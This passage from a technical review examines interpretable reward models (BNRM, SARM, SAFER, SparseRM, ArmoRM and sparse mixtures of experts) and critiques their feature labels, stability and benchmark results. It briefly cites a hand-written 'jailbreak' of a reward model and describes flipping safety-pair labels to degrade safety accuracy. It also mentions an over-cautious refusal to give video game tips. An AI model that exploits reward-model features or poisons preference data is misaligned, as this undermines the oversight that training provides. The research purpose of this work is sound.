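Extending the earlier two-factor example to several responses confirms that the factors are not unique. The weights stay at (1, 1), and three responses have scores of 3, 1 and 2. The following three sets of activations reproduce these scores exactly.

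| Score | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

All three sets are non-negative, and the first also meets the selective window condition for both factors. Reordering or rescaling cannot turn one set into another. The third set puts the whole score into one factor, which makes it an ordinary reward model with an unused extra term. Because its second factor is never active, it is also the sparsest solution, so requiring only sparsity would select it and leave the score as a single unexplained number.

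Real training provides even less information than this, because preference labels constrain only the differences between scores.

Non-negativity does exclude some mixtures. The earlier reward of f + 0.5c, for factual accuracy and clarity, cannot use f − c as a factor if that difference is sometimes negative. But it can use u = f + c and v = f with weights of 0.5 each, since

0.5(f + c) + 0.5f = f + 0.5c.

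Both u and v are non-negative, and u still mixes two properties.

Duan and colleagues' second theoretical claim, about generalisation, has a similar problem. They cite an error bound from sparse coding theory that grows as the dictionary's incoherence shrinks. Incoherence measures how far small groups of dictionary entries are from being linearly dependent. BNRM's dictionary Φ has one number per factor, so any two entries are linearly dependent. With two or more active factors, the incoherence is therefore zero and the bound is infinite.

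These arguments concern the mathematical guarantee and do not show that BNRM's factors change from run to run. One network computes all the activations from text, and training may lead it to similar factors each time. Finding out whether it does would require retraining the model.

### The same families in other runs

Duan and colleagues retrained BNRM four times: twice with a new random seed, once with Gemma 2 2B and once on Skywork's preference data. They sorted the described factors into seven families and report that all seven recur in every setting. The table counts the factors they list in each family. A factor in several families counts once in each.

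| Family | Main run | New seed 1 | New seed 2 | Gemma 2 2B | Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the prompt or leaks markers | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shallow or incomplete responses | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety refusal | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Concise mathematical style | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low-quality or chaotic output | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
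| Unsafe compliance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

According to this table, only four of the seven families appear in every setting. The first new seed has five of the seven, and the second has six.

Each factor belongs to one family in the main run, but in every other run some factors belong to two or more. Factor 146 in the Gemma 2 2B run belongs to shallow responses, step-by-step guidance and unsafe compliance. In the run with the first new seed, Factor 823 belongs to both safety refusal and unsafe compliance, which are opposite ways of handling a dangerous request. It may just respond to dangerous topics, in which case neither label describes it. The Skywork run has only eight different factors for its seven families, and four of them appear twice.

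Factor 343 is the paper's main example of a stable factor. Duan and colleagues call it a "safety refusal" factor here, although GPT-5 named it "safety misfire / low-quality reply". They match it to Factors 205, 823 and 917, which they describe as its counterparts in other seeds, but their list places all three in the same run, the first new seed. If one factor becomes three when the seed changes, only the broader family has recurred.

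The families are also so broad that some matches would probably occur by chance. Any reward model trained on chat data is likely to have some components that respond to refusals, lists or very short answers. If GPT-5 described the 20 largest components of an ordinary reward model, or 20 random directions in its hidden states, many might fall into the same seven groups. Duan and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

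A stronger test would compare the factors' activations rather than their labels. Researchers could run two versions of BNRM on the same few thousand responses and match each factor in one to the factor in the other with the most similar activations. If Factor 343 has a true counterpart, the two should be active on the same responses, and the match should be closer than the best match for randomly chosen directions.

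## Sparse autoencoder features as reward terms

BNRM learns its factors from preference labels, which give very little information about each response. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns its features from a network's hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers for every text.

An early blog post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied SAEs to a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the features that raised or lowered its score the most. The post also includes a "jailbreak" response written by hand using those features as a guide. Later work has made such features part of the reward.

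### Keeping the k largest activations

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions. Each concept has its own direction, and any one text uses only a few of them. For a hidden state x with d entries, a top-k SAE computes

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) )
x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder W_enc produces M candidate activations, where M is much larger than d. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, which gives z. Each column of the decoder W_dec is a direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is the constant vector b plus a sum of k of these directions, weighted by their activations in z. If the candidates are (0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4) and k is 2, then z is (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4), and x̂ is b plus 3.1 times the second column and 1.4 times the fourth.

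Training minimises the squared distance between a hidden state x and its reconstruction x̂. This loss does not measure whether the directions are meaningful. Researchers hope that the most efficient way to reconstruct many hidden states from a few directions is to use the directions that the network uses.

### SARM, step by step

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM in four steps:

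1. They ran about a billion tokens of web text through a Llama 3 model and collected the hidden states at the middle layer, but only at the last token of each sentence. That token is usually punctuation, and they expected its hidden state to reflect the sentence as a whole.
2. They trained a top-k SAE on these hidden states.
3. They discarded all the layers above the middle one, put the SAE's encoder in their place and froze it.
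4. They added a linear head, then trained the head and the layers below the encoder on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

As in BNRM, the score is a weighted sum, here of the activations z₁ to z_M at the response's final token, with weights w₁ to w_M from the linear head. M is 16 times the size of the hidden state, and k is 3/64 of that size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries in its hidden state, so it has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active at once. SARM's weights can have either sign, unlike BNRM's non-negative weights, so a feature for harmful advice can lower the score directly.

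### How readable is a sum of 192 terms?

A user can't realistically read all 65,536 labels, but needs only the labels of active features. Because two responses may activate different features, explaining one preference could still involve up to 384 terms.

A short list of terms would be enough if a few of them dominated. If all 192 contributions instead had the same size c and random signs, large positive and negative totals would mostly cancel, typically leaving a much smaller sum of about √192 × c, or 14c. Naming any ten terms would then explain little, because the other 182 could easily reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as traceable to a small number of features, but they do not report how much of a typical score difference the top ten or twenty explain.

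Fewer terms would probably have been enough. In a version built on a 3-billion-parameter model, reducing k from 144 to 48 lowered the average RewardBench 2 score only from 62.5% to 62.0%.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

SARM-4B is the lower half of the 8-billion-parameter model. SARM-2B and SARM-3B come from the same 3-billion-parameter model, cut at layers 14 and 21 of 28 respectively. The table gives scores in per cent, and its last column averages the five areas other than ties, which covers questions with several right answers.

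| Reward model | Average | Ties | Average without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| SARM-4B, SAE trained on every token | 71.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| SARM-4B, random encoder | 68.4 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| SARM-3B | 64.2 | 55.6 | 65.9 |
| SARM-2B | 62.5 | 56.0 | 63.8 |

SARM-4B beats Skywork's ordinary reward model with about half as many layers, so the sparse bottleneck does not seem to reduce accuracy much. Most of its lead comes from the ties, and it scores lower on safety (91.3% against 94.2%). Zhang and colleagues call its average the highest of any model they compared, but they left out the Skywork-Reward-V2 model that scores 84.1% on this benchmark.

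The SARM experiments don't include a control with an ordinary linear head on the same 16 layers, trained with the same settings, so we can't tell whether the features raise accuracy, lower it by a few points or make no difference. A different comparison replaces the SAE's encoder with a random linear layer of the same size. This lowers the average score by 5.2 points, so pretraining is useful. But the model with random features still beats two of the eight public reward models in the comparison, so high accuracy is weak evidence that SARM's features mean anything.

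### What GPT-4o calls the features

After training SARM, Zhang and colleagues ran it on RM-Bench, collected the texts that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o what those texts had in common.

| Feature | Weight | Label | Texts that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13950 | −0.00083 | Derogatory and offensive | A bar joke about nationalities; advice to live frugally and use aliases; a flippant warning about dying |
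| 34669 | −0.00089 | Risk-taking and consequences | Warnings that theft is risky, in answers that otherwise encourage it |
| 60427 | +0.00071 | Ethical considerations | An offer to answer more questions; advice about sensitive information; a suggestion to discuss equality |
| 57250 | +0.00035 | Numerical calculations and problem-solving | Worked algebra; two answers to a heat calculation |

GPT-4o found no significant deviations from the theme of Feature 13950, but the joke is the only example that contains an insult, and the insult is mild. Someone who knew only the label would not expect the feature to activate on advice to keep a low profile. GPT-4o's longer explanation covers that advice by adding "illegal" to the theme. The description then fits the examples better but is less useful for predicting when the feature will activate.

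Feature 57250 activates on two different answers, 2,496 joules and 2,508 joules, to what appears to be the same heat problem. The visible figures fit heating 50 grams of water by 12 degrees, for which the correct answer is 2,508 joules. The feature evidently tracks the topic, so its positive weight rewards calculation whether or not the result is right. Features can also overlap, as the same sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

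The labels may also describe activations that don't affect the score. Some of the listed texts, such as "To commit fraud, there are several steps you need to take", look like the opening of an answer. SARM scores only the final token, so a feature that activates on a harmful opening affects the reward only if it is still active on that token. As with BNRM, nobody tested whether a person or a model could use the labels to predict activations on new responses.

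### Training below a frozen encoder

Freezing the encoder fixes how it maps hidden states to activations, but a text's hidden states can still change because the layers that compute them are still being trained.

The effect on a feature follows from the score. Let eᵢ be the row of W_enc for feature i, so that its activation is eᵢ · (x − b). To raise the score of a preferred response, training pushes its hidden state x in the direction

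Σ wᵢeᵢ, summed over the active features.

If the rows overlap little, this changes each active zᵢ in proportion to wᵢ. Features with positive weights become more active in preferred responses, and features with negative weights become more active in rejected ones, whatever they represented before. SARM's second stage has no reconstruction loss to counteract this. A feature that once tracked insults could therefore come to respond to anything annotators rejected. This would explain the odd mixture in Feature 13950, although the feature may have been just as mixed from the start.

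The head's weights probably changed very little during training. Training took about 470 steps (three passes through 80,000 pairs in batches of 512) at a learning rate of 0.000004. If Zhang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser here, as they did for the SAE, each weight could change by roughly the learning rate per step, or about 0.002 in total. The layers below had billions of parameters that could adapt to the head.

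GPT-4o labelled the features after this training, so its labels at least describe the finished model. But the retraining may have changed the features, so the SAE's original training on general text is no longer enough reason to think they are readable. Researchers could check by passing the same responses through the original and retrained layers and comparing each feature's activations. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

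### Rescaling one safety feature

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust SARM's preferences by hand. They chose the feature most associated with safe responses in RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose clearly for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts.

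If the constant is m, the score of every response changes by exactly

(m − 1) wᵢzᵢ.

The size of the change therefore depends only on how active the feature is. The test shows that, on both datasets, the feature is active on safe responses and mostly inactive elsewhere. It can't show that the feature's label is right, because multiplying the weight of a mislabelled feature would change the score in the same way.

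The complement set's average could also hide the most important result, a rise in reward for rejected safety responses. If the feature responded to dangerous topics in general, it would raise the rewards of both preferred and rejected safety responses, and the choice between them would stay the same. If rejected safety responses made up a tenth of the complement set and gained one point each, they would raise its average by only 0.1. Plotting rejected safety responses separately, or reporting safety accuracy before and after, would have shown whether this happened.

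### SAFER: using features to find influential data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on the hidden states of an already trained reward model, which they leave unchanged. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. The SAE has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

To find the features that matter for safety, they add up each feature's activations over all preferred responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and compute

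s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and prevents rare features from getting extreme values. With h⁺ = 300, h⁻ = 100 and C = 100, s is 0.4. GPT-4o then rates the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety, and 32 features with the top rating remain. A preference pair scores high if its preferred response activates the "safe" features more, and the "unsafe" ones less, than its rejected response does.

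Shi and colleagues then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench, in per cent. The reward-based method chooses pairs by the difference between the reward model's own scores.

| Model | Pairs flipped | Safety: 0.5% flipped | Safety: 5% flipped | Chat: 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (92.3 safety, 89.4 chat before) | Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
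| | Reward-based | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| | SAFER | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 3 billion (94.9 safety, 89.1 chat before) | Random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| | Reward-based | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| | SAFER | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen pairs of the 102,000 lowered safety accuracy by 8 to 9 points, and even flipping 5% did not harm chat performance. The features clearly identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. The evidence that removing low-scoring pairs improves a model is weaker. Removing 4% worked best, raising safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger. But the larger model's safety score after removing 8% is 95.95% in one table and 94.83% in another, a gap of more than half the best gain.

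The new reward models do not contain the SAE, so both experiments test the features as a way to search a dataset. A simple classifier trained to recognise refusals might find many of the same pairs. Shi and colleagues also ranked pairs using scores from GPT-4o-mini. Flipping 5% of the pairs using that ranking hardly changed the safety score and lowered the chat score to 76.8%, so the GPT-4o-mini scores evidently did not single out safety pairs.

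In a smaller experiment that tested the reward model directly, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of Feature 3389, which responds to refusals and to discouraging violence, by five. The scores of preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. A quarter of the network lies between the feature and the score, so unlike with SARM, arithmetic did not guarantee this result. It is evidence that the feature influences the score, though it comes from only one feature and 40 pairs.

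People and GPT-4o gave the same safety rating to more than 80% of 500 randomly chosen features. Agreeing that a feature concerns safety is much easier than agreeing on what it does, and some descriptions conflict with the feature's score or group. Feature 1472 has the highest s, 0.59, so it is much more active in preferred responses, but GPT-4o describes it as content that engages in or promotes harm. Feature 11702 is in the "unsafe" group under the label "harmful or unsafe content", yet both GPT-4o and the human annotators describe it as avoiding harm. One of its examples includes a refusal to give video game tips because backstabbing is not a positive activity. The feature may track excessive caution, which preference annotators had good reason to reject.

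### SparseRM: choosing directions

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to build a lightweight reward model from about 1,000 preference pairs. They leave the language model frozen and use other researchers' published SAEs. For each feature, they compare how often it is active in preferred and in rejected responses, then keep the 128 features most associated with each type of response.

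They take the inner product of the full hidden state with the decoder direction of each of these 256 features, rather than using the features' activations, which are mostly zero for any one response. They then feed the resulting 256 numbers into a small network with 512 hidden units. This loses the sparsity that makes an SAE readable, because every direction now contributes a non-zero number to every response. The small network can also combine these numbers in any way, so the score is no longer a sum of labelled terms.

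The next table compares several inputs to the small network, all taken from Gemma 2 9B. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| SAE activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Selecting directions beats choosing them at random by 1.4 to 2.9 points. But the small network does at least as well when given the hidden state directly, without an SAE. That version is a simple probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations, and it is the baseline an SAE has to beat.

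Liu and colleagues argue that the advantage of their directions appears under distribution shift. They used each reward model to filter pairs that a policy had written, trained the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO and tested it. Policies trained with SparseRM scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF, 60.4% on Red-Teaming and 65.2% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.7%, 59.5% and 64.9% for policies trained with the probe. These differences could be due to chance, since the standard error of a score near 79% is about 1.3 points on a test set of 1,000 pairs.

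They also found that training data and policy-written data had higher cosine similarity in the 256 numbers than in the full hidden state. Discarding information alone can produce this result, since a representation that mapped every response to the same point would have a similarity of 1. Measuring both reward models' accuracy on labelled, policy-written pairs would have tested the claim directly.

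For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues looked up descriptions of the ten highest-ranked features. They list the four that they consider directly related to judging whether a statement is correct: concluding statements, negation or disagreement, joking, and untrue remarks. These are plausible cues for truthfulness, but the other six were evidently less clearly related to it.

### Random features and repeated runs

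The small gap between selected and random directions fits a wider result from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they first tested SAEs on artificial data in which each point was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 known true directions in a 100-dimensional space.

When every direction was equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common directions. SARM and SAFER both use the top-k type, which recovered the most directions, but their dictionaries could still lack a rare reason for rewarding a response.

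Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of where it began. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's behaviour.

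Readable descriptions and successful interventions are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's own features. The result does not make all SAE features meaningless, because a restricted SAE is only partly random and still learns something. But SARM's labels need to be compared with labels for a random-encoder version, since GPT-4o might have described that version's features almost as confidently.

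It is equally uncertain whether features recur. Korznikov and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 as evidence that SAEs are highly sensitive to their settings and starting values. Neither SARM nor SAFER includes a test that retrains the SAE from another random start and matches the features. Shi and colleagues did try dictionaries half and twice the size of the original. With these, flipping 5% of the pairs lowered safety accuracy to 65.0% and 68.4%, a stronger effect than with the original dictionary. The safety features as a group seem to survive a change of dictionary. This is similar to identifying a block of factors, and it doesn't show whether any single feature reappears.

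A feature can also have a convincing label and activate almost every time a behavior occurs without causing that behavior. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a feature associated with words such as "sorry" that was active in 97% of a model's refusals. Strengthening it produced no apologies, and a different feature controlled how the refusals began. The study examined a text-generating model rather than a reward model, but SAFER and SparseRM select features in much the same way, by how strongly or how often they activate on one kind of response.

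### Thirty-two features for a whole dataset

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller SAE to describe preference data. They convert each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The SAE has 32 features, about four of them active per pair, and learns how the two responses tend to differ. Because the features describe differences between responses to the same prompt, the free constant c(x) does not affect them.

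GPT-5 writes a description of each feature from five examples. A second model, GPT-5-mini, uses only the description to judge which response in each of 300 new pairs has more of the property. Movva and colleagues keep the feature if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's activations. SARM and BNRM lack this test of readability. But with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a description can pass while accounting for only 3% of the variation in activations.

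In one dataset, annotators had explained in writing why they preferred a response, and 60% of their reasons matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones. Three outside researchers judged that all 47 features that predicted preferences were interpretable.

The features are readable but predict labels less accurately than a fine-tuned reward model. Movva and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, where chance is 0.5. Over seven datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The comparison excludes mathematics, code and other questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

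To estimate what annotators prefer, they fit

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γ × difference in length)

for one feature z at a time. This removes the simple effect of length, but features that occur together can each get credit for the same preference. Movva and colleagues warn that the results are correlations. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, apparently because it was irrelevant to the prompts.

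The results make preference shift easier to see. In LMArena, which collects votes from users of a public chatbot site, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on one of these datasets will make mistakes on another even if it has learned the first dataset's labels perfectly, and training it on a mix of them gives it contradictory labels.

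Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned from preference data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on LMArena scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, far below chance. They flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in the other areas.

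## Reward models built from several experts

A single score cannot satisfy people who want different things from the same answer. A reward model can instead compute several scores and weight them according to the prompt. Such models usually have 5 to 20 parts, so a person could read a description of every part, which is impossible with the thousands of features in a typical sparse autoencoder.

### Nineteen named qualities

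The early version of this idea relied on labels. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which scores a response on 19 named qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty, verbosity and code readability. They froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model and fitted 19 linear heads to its final hidden state. Each head predicts a rating from people or a language model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A small network called a gate reads only the prompt and produces weights g_k(x), which are never negative and sum to 1. The score is

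r(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y).

The gate can give safety a large weight for prompts that could lead to a dangerous answer and a small weight for algebra questions. It learns to do this from about a million preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss, with everything else frozen.

The terms have readable names because people chose them before training. But training the heads required about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets, and a quality that nobody rated, such as humour, has no head.

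ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench. The reward model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The source of ArmoRM's gain over the reward model it was built on is unclear, because Wang and colleagues do not report a version with fixed weights and the gate was trained on additional pairs.

Each head is named after the attribute that raters judged, but it may respond to something else. Wang and colleagues found that most of their heads correlated strongly with verbosity. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. With a multiple of 0.3, the term called "honesty" is predicted honesty minus 0.3 times predicted verbosity.

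The labels also do not explain the network behind the heads. Nadaf measured the layer at which the difference between two responses' scores reached half its final size. In an ordinary Skywork reward model, this happened about 90% of the way through the layers for every quality tested. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes the variation to the gated heads but did not test this by removing the gate.

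### Learning the parts from preference pairs

A mixture-of-experts reward model needs no ratings. It has K experts, each a linear head that gives its own score r_k, and a router that does the job of ArmoRM's gate. The router computes a number s_k(x) for each expert from the prompt and converts these numbers into routing weights:

π_k(x) = exp(s_k(x)) / (exp(s₁(x)) + … + exp(s_K(x))).

The score is then a sum of expert contributions,

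r(x, y) = π₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y).

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train such a model as if each preference pair came from one of K hidden groups of annotators. The loss for a pair is

−log [ π₁(x) σ(r₁(x, y⁺) − r₁(x, y⁻)) + … + π_K(x) σ(r_K(x, y⁺) − r_K(x, y⁻)) ].

A single Bradley–Terry model provably has an error it cannot remove when groups of annotators disagree. Suppose half the annotators prefer the shorter of two answers with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The best single prediction is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69. Knowing each annotator's group could lower the loss to 0.33, but the mixture's router sees only the prompt. If the prompt gives no hint of the group, the mixture also predicts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, with the same loss. Training on these labels therefore does little to make the model separate groups that ask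 the same questions.

Shen and colleagues tested their experts on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which the better of two responses depends on a stated criterion. One expert chose the clearer response in every clarity pair but the more creative one in only 33% of creativity pairs. Another chose the clearer response in 28% of clarity pairs and the more creative one in 90% of creativity pairs. Nine of the ten experts clearly favor either precision or creativity, so the model learned fewer distinct preferences than it had experts.

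The best expert for each criterion averaged 92.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. The 92.1% figure overstates the method's accuracy because the experts were chosen using the test results. When a router learned the weights from 50 labelled examples per criterion, accuracy was 82.2%.

### Pushing the experts apart

MiCRo's training pushes the router towards equal weights so that no expert takes over. In June 2026, Wang, Mu and colleagues tried the opposite in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Reward Models Learn Interpretable and Specialized Experts*, adding three terms to the same loss. The paper's later version is titled *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*.

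- The sparsity term penalises the entropy of the routing weights for each prompt. Scaled entropy is 1 when all experts have equal weight and 0 when one expert has all of it.
- The balance term rewards high entropy in the average weights over a batch, so that different prompts use different experts.
- The diversity term penalises the squared correlation between any two experts' score differences.

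Five experts were trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, without topic labels. Each expert was then labelled with the most common of four topics (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) among the prompts on which it received the most weight. Purity is the percentage of an expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that match its label. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on its topic minus the average accuracy of all five experts on that topic, in percentage points.

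| Model | Accuracy | Routing entropy | Topics found | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 70.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Plain mixture | 71.9 | 0.998 | 2 of 4 | 48.4 | −0.5 |
| MiCRo | 71.7 | 1.000 | 2 of 4 | 51.6 | 0.1 |
| Sparse mixture | 69.6 | 0.200 | 4 of 4 | 85.6 | 5.8 |

The sparse mixture clearly sorts questions by topic. About 41% of the test questions are academic, so a purity near 50% is only slightly better than no sorting. But purity is sensitive to the training settings. Doubling the weight of the balance term lowered it to 67.2%. A run with all three terms switched off should match the plain mixture in the table, but its purity was 74.4%, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

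Specialisation also overstates how good the experts are, because it compares them only with each other. On academic questions, the two "academic" experts were 65.8% and 67.6% accurate, compared with 77.6% for the single reward model. Only the cooking expert was more accurate than the single model on its own topic. The "fiction" expert was the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions as well as on fiction. Its label describes the prompts it receives and is a poor guide to its abilities. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to this mismatch between routing weights and experts' strengths.

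### Descriptions of real preference data

For data without known topics, Wang and colleagues trained 20 experts and asked a language model to describe the 20 prompts that gave each expert the most weight. They checked each description on 200 test prompts, much as Movva and colleagues did. A second model judged which prompts matched the description, and fidelity is the correlation between those judgements and the expert's routing weights.

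| Base model and training data | Accuracy: single | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: sparse | Fidelity: plain | Fidelity: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, preference-700K | 83.5 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B, preference-700K | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3B, LMArena | 64.6 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

On preference-700K, which combines public preference datasets, the sparse mixture is at most one point less accurate than the plain mixture and still slightly more accurate than a single reward. On LMArena, both mixtures are less accurate than a single reward, the sparse one by 4.3 points.

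Fidelity improves in every case, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in routing weights. Descriptions also overlap, with three of the 20 experts in the main model receiving requests for harmful or illegal content. The routing weights of two of these three have a correlation of 0.96. Another expert's description, which is about software engineering advice, has a fidelity of −0.19, so that expert tends to get less weight on prompts that match it.

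Five annotators rated the sparse mixture's groups of prompts as significantly more coherent than those of the other models. Their ratings of the written descriptions did not differ significantly between the models.

Wang and colleagues also intervened on the routing weights of ten experts trained on RPR. For each criterion, they raised the weight of the expert most associated with it. Setting that weight to 1 corrected more than 60% of the pairs that the other experts had got wrong, and they report that it made few correct pairs wrong. The other experts have no effect at that weight, so the 60% is the chosen expert's accuracy on those pairs, and chance is 50%. Raising the weights of randomly chosen experts also changed many preferences.

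### Recombining experts for a new preference

RPR comes close to a pure preference shift, because the ranking of the same two responses can reverse when the criterion changes. When it does, a fixed reward model must rank the pair wrongly under one of the criteria. The single model trained on preference-700K was 85.9% accurate when the criterion was factual accuracy and 18.5% when it was creativity.

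To adapt a mixture, Wang and colleagues froze the experts and retrained only the router on 50 pairs for each of seven criteria. They used the Hedge algorithm, as MiCRo does, which sets a target weight for each expert in proportion to

current weight × exp(−expert's loss on the pair / τ).

With τ = 0.001, an expert whose loss is 0.01 lower than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. The router therefore learns to imitate a rule that gives nearly all the weight to whichever expert fits each pair best. The table shows average percentage accuracy over the seven criteria before and after adaptation. HyRe is an ensemble of 20 reward models with adjustable weights.

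| Model | 700K: before | 700K: after | LMArena: before | LMArena: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 46.3 | 72.1 | 57.4 | 79.2 |
| Plain mixture | 43.9 | 53.5 | 62.3 | 78.7 |
| MiCRo | 43.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 76.4 |
| HyRe | 43.5 | 49.5 | 63.0 | 80.0 |

With preference-700K, the sparse mixture gains far more than the others, although they all start at nearly the same level. With LMArena, it gains the most mainly because it starts lowest, and HyRe finishes slightly ahead of it. A test on simulated users gave a gain of only 2.5 points.

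ArmoRM's accuracy rose only from 42.2% to 42.9% when it was adapted with the data used to adapt the 700K-trained models. Its accuracy did not change on five of the seven criteria, so the adaptation may not have worked.

The large gain may not come from the experts being readable. All the experts are linear heads on the same hidden state, so for any one prompt the mixture is a single linear head with weights π₁w₁ + … + π_K w_K. If the experts' weight vectors are nearly parallel, changing the routing weights hardly changes this head. The diversity term makes the experts point in different directions, so the router can change the head more, whether or not anyone can describe the experts. Fitting one new linear head to the same 50 pairs would have been a useful control.

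The results offer mixed support. When the reward model was adapted to factual accuracy, the expert that gained the most weight was one for summarising or extracting information from a text, which is plausible. For innovativeness, it was one for questions with false or absurd premises, which is harder to explain.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies against adapted reward models. On 200 test prompts, a judge preferred the policy adapted for creativity in 53.0% of comparisons and the unadapted one in 45.5%. The difference is only 15 comparisons, which chance could easily produce.

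### Why the larger routing weight may not decide

The descriptions above are all about prompts. An expert that receives "competitive mathematics problems" might reward correct answers, long derivations or boxed results, and its routing weights cannot distinguish these possibilities. In August 2026, members of the same group addressed this in a second paper. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, define an expert's contribution contrast as

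Δc_k = π_k(x) × [r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻)].

An expert's contrast is large only if the expert has a substantial routing weight and scores the two responses differently. The K contrasts add up to the difference between the two responses' total scores.

Take two experts and two responses, A and B:

| | Routing weight | Score for A | Score for B | Contribution to A minus contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
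| Expert 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 × 1.0 = +0.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 × (−3.0) = −0.9 |

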